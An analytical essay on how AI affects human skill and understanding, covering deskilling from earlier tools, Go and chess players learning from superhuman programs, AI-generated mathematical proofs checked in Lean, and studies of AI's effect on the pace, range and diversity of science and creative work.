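People had similar worries about earlier tools, and the best-known one, about calculators, turned out to be mostly wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills. In a 2025 meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, Benge and Scullin found that people who used digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment.

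The second result is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Someone in the early stages of dementia may give up a smartphone because it has become confusing, which would make technology look protective even if it did nothing. Older people also learned to read, calculate and find their way long before they owned these devices, so their good health is some evidence against deskilling but almost none about never-skilling.

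The calculator studies did involve children who were still learning, but a calculator does only part of a word problem. In a problem about mixing two kinds of coffee at different prices, for example, the student still has to decide what to multiply and whether the answer makes sense. A chatbot can do those steps too. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses Shaw and Nave's term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer as one's own with hardly any checking, and contrasts this with handing over only the arithmetic.

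The contrast depends on the lesson as well as the tool. A calculator does the whole task if the task is long division, so a teacher who wants children to learn it has to put the calculators away. A chatbot does only part of a longer problem if students use it just for the arithmetic. The calculator studies therefore give some reason for optimism about AI that does part of a task, but very little about AI that does all of it. As AI improves, schools will find it harder to set work that it can't do. The ALEKS researchers expect that students will be able to use AI even for graph problems as it learns to operate a web browser.

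Satellite navigation is a closer comparison because it takes over the whole job of finding a route. In a 2020 study by Dahmani and Bohbot, habitual users had worse spatial memory, and their memory declined more steeply over three years. Following people over time makes it less likely, though still possible, that the link arose because people with a poor sense of direction used the device more. The loss, if real, has been easy to live with, since getting lost is rarely a disaster and the device usually works.

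Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots who relied on automation could still handle the controls well, but had become worse at keeping track of the plane's situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. If the same happens with AI, people could keep the routine parts of a skill while losing the judgement they would need when the AI makes a mistake, and a test of routine work might not detect the loss.

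A machine that does only part of a task can also take away people's chance to learn, by letting an expert work with less help. After hospitals introduced surgical robots, an expert at the console could do more of an operation alone, so trainees had less to do. In 2019 Beane described how the usual ways of learning surgery stopped working for many trainees, while some found other ways to practise. The experts still operated well, so no one could have told from the quality of their operations that fewer new surgeons were learning.

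AI can do more of what students and professionals are trying to learn than any of these earlier tools could. Chess is a better test of the effects of such a capable tool, because computers have long played the whole game better than any human.

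## What people have learned from stronger machines in chess, Go and mathematics

Most of the tools described so far help people learn what others already know. A machine that is better than every human at a task might also teach people something nobody knew. Chess and Go are good places to look for evidence of this because players have recorded their moves for generations.

### A practice partner that is always free

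Strong players could learn little from the first chess computers, which went on sale in the West in the late 1970s. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a shortage of microchips kept them out of the Soviet Union. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) measured the computers' effect by comparing the period when only the West had them with the period when both sides did, using more than 500,000 tournament games and over 20,000 players. Access to a computer improved players' results.

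The machines of that time were much weaker than the best humans, so the gain can't have come mainly from superhuman ideas. Gaessler and Piezunka attribute the gain to practice. Good human opponents were scarce and a computer was always available, which suggests that people without strong players nearby had the most to gain. But the computers didn't make typical human mistakes, so players who trained with them didn't learn to exploit those mistakes.

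### Go before and after AlphaGo

Machines had more to teach after March 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game in which players compete to surround territory. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. In every position, they had another superhuman program, KataGo, choose its own move and estimate the chance of winning after each choice:

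decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's move 52%, the player scores 97.

The quality of Go play hardly rose in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then climbed sharply. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, cites a study by Choi and colleagues that found a gain of about two percentage points within two years of the first free program like AlphaGo. Younger players improved much more than older ones. The review also describes the best evidence that AI caused the improvement. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

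Players copied some of what they saw. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) notes that human moves have matched such programs' choices far more often since 2017. If copying were the whole explanation, players would only have replaced one set of memorised openings with another.

Shin and colleagues tested this partly by measuring novelty. In each game they found the first move that produced a sequence nobody in the records had played before, and they counted the game as more novel the earlier that move came. After superhuman programs appeared, this move suddenly started coming earlier, even though it should come later as the records grow and players use up the short sequences. New moves also got better, going from an average of 0.61 points worse than familiar moves before AI to only 0.09 points worse afterwards.

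Other results also suggest that players' judgement improved. Moves 21 to 50 got better, and players can hardly have memorised these, because by move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that is new to the records. The roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice also improved, as did replies to opponents who had just departed from its preferred line. Novelty still rose when Shin and colleagues added 600,000 AI moves to the records as if they predated AlphaGo's victory.

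Players may have remembered general patterns from AI games and tried them wherever they seemed to fit, and none of these tests rules this out. But fitting a known pattern to a new position is a large part of skill at Go, and it meets one of the two conditions for understanding, using knowledge in new cases. Records of moves can't show whether the players could also explain why their new moves were better.

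Human players have improved but still can't compete with the machines. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has been rated above 3,900 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. By the standard formula, a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. People can therefore learn a lot from a machine and still need another machine to check whether a baffling move is a mistake.

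### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players had to work out for themselves what the programs were doing. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract ideas from a program and teach them directly. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers proceeded as follows:

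1. They collected positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero, one slightly better than the other, disagreed about the best move. A disagreement at that level probably involves an advanced idea.
2. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with inferior lines it had considered. While AlphaZero evaluates a position, its network produces thousands of internal numbers, written *z*. The researchers looked for weights *v*, as few of them as possible, that satisfied *v* · *z*(chosen line) ≥ *v* · *z*(inferior line) at every step. Each set of weights was a candidate concept. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.
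3. They tested whether each concept could help a weaker player, by training an early version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and then giving that version new ones. They required a student that initially agreed with the full program on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did. This removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

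Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters. The researchers turned some of those that passed into chess puzzles for four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster tried a first set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
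| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king enough that White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without that weakness, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

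Four players could be enough to show that people can learn such ideas, if AlphaZero's solutions caused the improvement. But the trial had no comparison group, so the grandmasters may have improved because they had warmed up or had learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility and call the study a proof of concept. The average gain is also less certain than the paper suggests. They report a gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but performance improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, which implies an ordinary standard error across concepts of at least 0.3.

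A study of four world champions also can't show whether ordinary players could learn the same ideas. Nobody knows exactly what the champions learned, because the puzzles came without descriptions and the researchers admit they can't always tell what the examples of a concept have in common.

### Verified proofs and understood ones

Mathematicians usually want to know why a result is true, whereas a chess player can win with a move they can't explain. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston argued that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of this. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check a huge number of cases. Thurston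 thought the controversy that followed came from people's desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

A computer can now check a proof if someone writes out every step in a formal language such as Lean. People still have to trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. But they don't have to follow the argument, so they can know that a theorem is true without understanding why.

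On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

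Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error in one invalidated the other two, and revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs may contain serious errors.

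Specialists understood one result unusually fast. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. It states that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. The weaker "quasi" version states only that none has a real part above some fixed number less than 1, and OpenAI claims bounds of 7/8 and 11/12 in its manuscripts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how number theorists worked through the argument less than two weeks after its release. One of them, Alexander Dunn, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

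This is a good example of people gaining an understanding from AI that nobody had before, since the proof revealed connections that experts had missed. But it was easier to understand than most, partly because it used techniques that Dunn and his colleague Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered, and partly because people had edited the 11/12 manuscript to make it readable. Even so, kwnorton reports in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that on 22 October Dunn would say only that he believed the manuscript was correct, and that the review was continuing.

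Later results were harder to understand. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists confirmed that the Lean code matched the problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page proof.

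On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He released 17 million lines of Lean code. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that he published no readable version because Claude's attempts at one ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one line of the code per second, for eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid, but they expect to spend months finding out what ideas the proof contains.

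| Result | What people have confirmed | Time taken | What people understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Specialists have read the argument and believe one version is correct | About two weeks, with review continuing | How it combines known ideas |
| Soundness of Yang–Mills theory | The Lean code addresses the right problem | 15 days | Only part of the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | Every step of the Lean code is valid | 1 day | Little so far |

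The proof that people understood least was checked fastest, because a computer checked it. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes steering Claude towards a combination of two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, before Claude went beyond what he could follow. He expects the proof to become much shorter. If he's right, people could come to understand it within a few years, as they and AI systems rewrite the argument.

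A Lean proof may not help people understand the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the code does prove the result, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A reader could therefore study the paper without learning the argument that the computer checked.

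A proof can be useful even if nobody understands it. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers on what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and a proof like this would let them use those results. But they might find it harder to apply the proof's methods to other problems. On Thurston's view, they would know that the hypothesis is true but would still have most of their work to do, which is to understand why.

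### What made games favourable

Go players had several advantages that other learners may lack. They could use a program to check within seconds how good a move was, then try another move in the same position. Tournaments tested how well they played without the program, so copying its moves at home was useful only if it improved their own play. Programming contests without AI give competitors the same incentive. Professional Go players were also highly motivated, and they kept their tournaments and audience even after machines could beat them.

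Mathematicians can get quick feedback, at least on proofs written in Lean. But credit goes mostly to whoever is first, so a mathematician who proves a theorem a week after an AI gets little. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. He fears that people will stop sharing promising ideas. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed out their own result because of a rumoured AI proof in their field.

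Thurston saw a human version of this problem in the 1970s, when he proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians advised students to avoid the subject. He had published his proofs without explaining enough of the thinking behind them. In later work he put much more effort into helping others understand his ideas, and the field around him grew. AI developers could similarly release fewer results with better explanations. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI has promised to explain its results better in future and plans to fund workshops on what they mean.

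Experimental science has slower feedback than mathematics, and politics has hardly any that people can trust. Suppose an AI system recommends a pension reform that the responsible minister can't fully follow. The effects may take thirty years to appear, and nobody will see what would have happened under another policy. People will also disagree about whether the reform worked, because it helped some of them at the expense of others, whereas both players in a game of Go agree on who won. Go professionals have to play without AI, but the minister doesn't have to govern without it, so the minister's lack of understanding may never become obvious.

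Institutions could create some of these conditions. A parliament could make ministers explain and defend an AI-assisted policy without access to the AI, although a fluent explanation can still be wrong. The Clay Mathematics Institute already requires more than a valid proof for its million-dollar Riemann hypothesis prize. According to Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*, a solution must also appear in a qualifying journal, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win broad acceptance among mathematicians.

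## Publication records on AI and the pace and range of science

A computer can check a formal proof even when nobody understands it. Most sciences have no such test, so researchers who want to know whether AI speeds up discovery usually count publications. Publication records cover whole fields over decades, which no trial could do. But the number of papers doesn't directly measure discovery, and because scientists choose for themselves whether to use AI, differences between those who use it and those who don't may have other causes.

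### Forty-one million papers

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is one of the largest studies of this kind. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI instead of using it.

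To find the papers that used AI, the researchers trained a language model on titles and abstracts, with papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. The model's labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample (an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect). It identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75% of the total.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project after an average of 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 for those who didn't.

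These gaps probably exaggerate what AI does for a scientist. In their analysis of careers, Hao and colleagues count anyone who has published an AI paper as an AI user, so prolific scientists have more chances to qualify. If every paper had a 1% chance of involving AI, a scientist with 5 papers would have about a 5% chance of counting as a user, and one with 50 papers about a 40% chance, even if AI did nothing for either. AI users still had an advantage when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which they take as evidence that AI itself helps. But one of two such scientists may later win a large grant, which pays for both more papers and more computing. Hao and colleagues accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

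The estimates have also changed a lot between versions of the study. The first version, *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), used a different set of 67.9 million papers. It reported that AI users published 67% more papers, received 3.16 times as many citations and became leaders four years earlier.

Most of this AI was very different from a chatbot. The study's era of generative AI begins only in 2023, and the most common methods over the whole period include older statistical techniques for sorting data and networks that recognise images. The study also does not count scientists who use a chatbot to suggest ideas or write code without mentioning it in the abstract. Hao and colleagues say the pattern has continued since 2023, but call that part of their analysis preliminary.

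### What the narrowing measures

To compare the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, which places papers on similar subjects close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random and measured:

range = distance from the centre of the sample to the paper farthest from it

They did the same for 1,000 papers without AI and repeated the process 1,000 times. The typical range was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in over 70% of the more than 200 subfields.

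The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics scientists study. But the figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Papers that share a method will often cover a narrower range of topics than papers that don't. Studies that use telescopes, for example, cover a narrower range than studies that don't, but this doesn't mean that telescopes narrowed science. Shared terms such as "neural network" might also make AI abstracts look more alike than their subjects are. Because AI papers are under 1% of the total, science as a whole would narrow only if scientists who take up AI abandoned topics that nobody else pursues.

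That could still happen as more scientists adopt AI, because they use it most where data are plentiful, according to the study. Funding and a topic's earlier popularity made little difference. Hao and colleagues worry that questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are scarce, will be studied less. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) adds that scholars might choose a topic because it suits AI and will attract attention, not because it matters.

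The other often-quoted result is that AI reduces scientists' engagement with one another by 22%. Engagement here means how often papers that cite the same study also cite each other. Ten such papers make 45 pairs. If nine of those pairs were linked by a citation, a 22% reduction would leave about seven. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular problem without building on each other's work.

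A less worrying explanation is that scientists in different fields cite an AI paper because they use its method, and so have little reason to cite each other. The study also found that papers citing an AI paper cover a slightly wider range of subject matter (by 3.46%) than papers citing an ordinary one, which supports this explanation. As evidence of duplicated work, Hao and colleagues point out that the closest pairs of papers that don't cite each other are much closer in subject than the closest pairs that do. But they sampled about ten times as many pairs that don't cite each other, so the closest pair would probably have been among them anyway.

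Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026) says the narrowing need not be bad, and Hao and colleagues agree that overlapping work can help scientists replicate results and reach practical solutions. The danger is that everyone improves the same approach while a better one goes unexplored.

### How AlphaFold widened a field

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, seems to have had the opposite effect. Finding one protein's shape by experiment can take months or years and cost around $100,000. In July 2021, DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes.

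Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, used the release of AlphaFold as a natural experiment. Scientists had already found the shapes of 8% of the 546,646 proteins in the study by experiment, so AlphaFold added little for those. It provided a lot of new information about the rest. If AlphaFold changed what biologists study, research on the remaining 92% should have grown relative to research on the 8%.

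| Stage of research | What Hill and Stein measured | Change after AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|
| Finding shapes by experiment | New shapes deposited in a public database | No noticeable change |
| Working out shapes unlike any known one | Share that used an AlphaFold prediction as a starting point | From almost none to over 50% |
| Basic research on proteins with no earlier shape | Papers, relative to proteins with a known shape | Up 16–25% on average, and 35–40% by 2024 |
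| Early drug research on the same proteins | Tests of how chemicals bind to them, relative to proteins with a known shape | No detectable change |

AlphaFold probably caused the shift, because the two groups had followed similar trends before 2021, and by 2024 papers on the newly revealed proteins cited AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers on the others did.

Research shifted towards the unsolved proteins, but the total may not have increased. By one of Hill and Stein's counts, the database they used held 39% fewer papers a year on the already solved proteins from 2022 onwards, and 26% fewer on the unsolved ones. The fall may mean that the curators, who read each paper before adding it, hadn't caught up. The shift was also modest. Biologists had published about 14 times as many papers per solved protein as per unsolved one, and afterwards they still published about 12 times as many.

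Early drug research could have grown as much as basic research did, since the 95% interval implied by the estimate runs from a 22% fall to a 34% rise. Drug companies also keep many of their tests secret, so the records may miss some of this research. If the gap is real, Hill and Stein think the most likely reason is that a company can't tell from a protein's shape alone what the protein does or whether it matters in a disease. Biologists have to find that out first, and the extra basic research may be the start of that work.

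AlphaFold could widen the range of biological research because it supplied information about neglected proteins. Most AI methods are useful only for subjects that already have plentiful data. AlphaFold needed plenty of data too, but it could learn from the roughly 130,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over five decades and apply what it learned to other proteins. Few fields have a comparable collection.

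Hao and colleagues' method can also misclassify papers. Only about 2% of the protein papers cite AlphaFold, and many biologists who benefit from it would have no reason to mention AI in a title or abstract, so the method would count their papers as work without AI. If an AI tool opened up new topics, such papers could widen the range of topics in the comparison group and make AI papers look narrower.

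AlphaFold may also have widened the range of people doing the research. Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025) report in *AI-qualizing Science* that researchers at lower-ranked universities gained a larger share of papers in top journals. But Hill and Stein cite a study by Yu, who found that already productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, and that this widened the gap in citations.

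AI systems that choose research topics themselves look less promising for now. For *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had AI agents generate 219,655 research ideas. The ideas were more alike than human papers in the same area, and stayed closer to the papers the agents started from than later human work did. Scientists and reviewers reject many human ideas before publication, so the study doesn't compare people's first ideas with the agents'. Still, the result suggests that a laboratory shouldn't leave its choice of questions to such agents.

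More capable AI might affect science differently. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills gaps between things people already know. Moderately capable AI makes familiar areas easier to work in, so scientists stay there. They move to more novel questions only when AI can fill large gaps. Economic growth can then slow because knowledge is spread more thinly. If Gans is right, records that end in 2025 are a poor guide to the range of science in 2035, and a wider range would not always be better.

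### More papers and less information about their quality

Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimate that, by September 2024, language models had helped to write up to 22% of computer science papers and up to 9% of papers in mathematics and in *Nature*'s family of journals. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how researchers' output changes when they start using such models. They analyzed 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. They identified AI-assisted writing by its word choice and treated each author's first such paper as the start of their AI use.

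After adopting AI, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (social science and law), relative to similar authors who hadn't. These figures may be too high for the same reason as Hao and colleagues' were. The detector has five chances to find AI use by someone who writes five papers in a year, and it can record an author as an adopter only in a month when they post something.

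Much of the gain seems to come from easier writing. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, who are less likely to be native English speakers, posted 43% to 89% more papers. Researchers with "Caucasian" names at institutions in English-speaking countries posted 24% to 46% more. A biologist who no longer spends weeks correcting her English can publish work that was already good enough. This benefits science, but it increases the number of papers without increasing the number of discoveries.

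Complex prose has also become a less reliable sign of quality. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to appear in a journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with its help. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference. They conclude that complex AI-written prose often disguises weak research. Reviewers might instead have recognised the AI style and marked it down, but either way editors can no longer take complex prose as a sign of care.

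Publishing more papers could leave scientists understanding less. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 50 of which contain something important, and a scientist has time to read 200. If she can't tell in advance which are important, she will find about ten of the 50. If AI raises the total to 1,500 and the number of important papers stays the same, she will find fewer than seven. She could still find more than ten if AI also helped her choose what to read.

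There is some evidence against the fear that AI sends everyone to the same famous papers. In February 2023, Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues compared the arXiv documents that people then reached through Bing with those they reached through Google. Bing users opened books at a 26% higher rate, and the papers they opened were newer and less cited. The citations of authors who adopted language models shifted slightly in the same direction. For instance, their references were about four and a half months newer. However, authors can cite a book without reading it.

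### Illusions of understanding

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued that AI could leave scientists believing they understand more than they do. Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, outlines their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists see AI as an objective collaborator that can overcome human bias, so they trust it too much.
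2. It gives them confident-looking results from data they have never fully engaged with.
3. They mistake possession of the results for understanding of the subject.
4. Because many scientists rely on the same tools, trained on the same data, their questions and methods converge into a "scientific monoculture".

For example, a hydrologist might have a model that predicts floods accurately on fifty rivers. She can list the measurements it uses and may feel that she knows why rivers flood. When somebody builds a dam, the predictions fail and she can't say why. The fourth step makes such a mistake harder to discover, because colleagues who use the same model will overlook the same gap in their understanding.

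However, scientists have always relied on things they don't fully understand. Few doctors could explain the physics of an MRI scanner, but they can rely on it because other people understand how it works. This is a good reply to the worry about an individual scientist, but not to the worry about a whole field, because nobody can explain how some AI models reach their results.

The way structural biologists have used AlphaFold is a better reason for optimism. Hill and Stein cite a careful check of about 100 of its predictions, in which roughly 10% of the components it had placed "very confidently" were in the wrong position. Biologists kept doing experiments at the same rate as before and used the predictions as starting points. Some may simply have preferred the work they were trained for, but top journals continued to publish their results.

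AlphaFold also helped biologists explain a step in fertilization that nobody could before. The biochemist Andrea Pauli's team knew that zebrafish eggs need a protein called Bouncer for fertilization, but not how it recognises sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for another protein led them to suspect that Bouncer recognises three sperm proteins joined together, and their experiments supported the idea. The experiments gave the team a way to find out if they were wrong, which someone with an illusion of understanding lacks.

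Messeri and Crockett's argument therefore looks strongest where checking is slow or scientists have stopped doing it. Publication records can't show how common these situations are. A direct test would be to have scientists explain an AI's result and then predict what would happen in a new case, without the AI.

AI may also reduce the number of people learning to do such checks. Hao and colleagues found that teams behind AI papers had an average of 2.0 junior scientists, compared with 2.9 on other teams. AI might not be the cause, since computer-based projects may always have needed fewer junior scientists. But if AI does replace their work, fewer people will learn research by doing it, much as surgical robots left trainees with less to do.

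### What holds research back

Requarth thinks the main obstacles to faster science are administration, funding and career incentives, rather than analysis. He compares AI to extra lanes on a road that leads to a tollbooth. A former official he cites says scientists in the United States spend about 45% of their time on administration. They receive their first major independent grant at an average age of 45. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, accepts about 19% of applications. Universities judge scientists by papers and grants, so scientists choose safe projects that will produce both.

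As with the parliament that still had to consult, draft and vote, speeding up one part of the work can do only so much:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times as fast that part becomes. If analysis and writing take 30% of a project's time and AI makes them ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.4 times as fast. If administration really takes 45% of a scientist's time, making everything else instantaneous would make the scientist's work only 2.2 times as fast.

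AI can also fill in forms, but that may not help much. If it lets scientists submit 50% more applications and the funder's budget stays the same, the success rate falls from 19% to about 13%. Each application takes less effort, but reviewers have more to read. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI could check claims and methods for reviewers, though they are unsure whether this would help or create new problems.

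AlphaFold is a counterexample to the strongest version of Requarth's view. Biologists had the same grant system before and after July 2021, yet a new tool changed what they studied within a few years. Requarth accepts that AI built for a specific scientific problem can produce breakthroughs, and doubts mainly that general-purpose tools will. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, likewise expect gains to vary by field and by stage of research. They see AI mainly as a way to search huge numbers of possible combinations, which helps most where data are plentiful, and they expect human judgement to remain necessary where data are sparse.

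Administrative limits also apply less to AI systems that do research themselves, since they don't spend 45% of their time on paperwork. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century of progress in a decade depends on such systems. But Hill and Stein warn that clinical trials would still be a bottleneck, so even vast improvements in the earlier stages of research may not lead to many more approved drugs soon.

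### Looking for discovery itself

Nobody appears to have directly measured whether AI leads scientists to discover more. The closest study from 2026 is *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, which scores papers for novelty and citations. Papers by researchers who used AI scored higher on both, although the results depended on how the researchers used it.

This seems to conflict with Hao and colleagues' finding, but both could be right. A hundred geologists might each apply the same kind of neural network to a different rock for the first time. Each paper would score well for novelty because it combined ideas that nobody had combined before, but the hundred papers would be very similar. A new combination can also be worthless, and the study covers only published papers, so it can't show how many AI-assisted ideas failed.

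A better measure would start with a list of open questions, drawn up before anyone knew which ones AI could answer. It would then count how many of those questions scientists settled and how many of the answers held up when replicated. Mathematicians come closest to having such lists. In biology or medicine, replication alone could take years, so the results would describe AI systems that were already several generations out of date.

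## Experiments on whether AI makes people think alike

Publication records don't establish whether AI itself narrows people's ideas, but experiments can test this directly. Most use small creative tasks, such as inventing a toy or writing a very short story. Only a few use questions with right answers, although such questions matter more for a society's ability to correct its mistakes.

### How researchers measure sameness

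Most studies compare texts by turning each one into a list of numbers, as Hao and colleagues did with scientific abstracts. For two texts with lists *A* and *B*,

similarity = (*A* · *B*) ÷ (length of *A* × length of *B*)

Identical texts get a similarity score of 1, and texts with almost nothing in common score close to 0. But the score also reflects subject, format and style. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that two AI answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as when one compares time to a river and the other compares it to a thief.

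Researchers can instead count distinct ideas. A simple count is misleading if nearly everyone has the same idea, so some studies calculate an effective number from the share *p* of answers that each idea receives:

effective number of ideas = e^(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

Two equally common ideas count as 2, but if one appears in 90% of the answers and the other in the remaining 10%, they count as only about 1.4.

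For judgements that can be right or wrong, such as forecasts and diagnoses, researchers can measure how much people's answers vary and whether their errors go in the same direction. Low variation can mean that everyone is close to the truth or that everyone has made the same mistake, so researchers can interpret it only if they know the right answer.

### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group had no AI, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning who had been offered AI.

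Readers rated stories by writers who were offered five ideas 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, a measure that included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story. The writers who had scored lowest on an earlier creativity test gained the most, and those who had scored highest gained almost nothing.

But the stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, the similarity between a story and the average of the others in its group rose from about 90.0 without AI to 90.8 with one AI idea and 90.7 with up to five. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) describes the larger increase as a 10.7% rise in similarity, but 10.7% is the increase as a share of the range of scores in the group without AI. Similarity itself rose by about 1%. That still isn't trivial, because short stories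 for the same audience all score close to 90 anyway, and the increase is about half a standard deviation of the stories' scores.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. Each writer has a good reason to use AI, even if readers end up with a narrower choice of stories.

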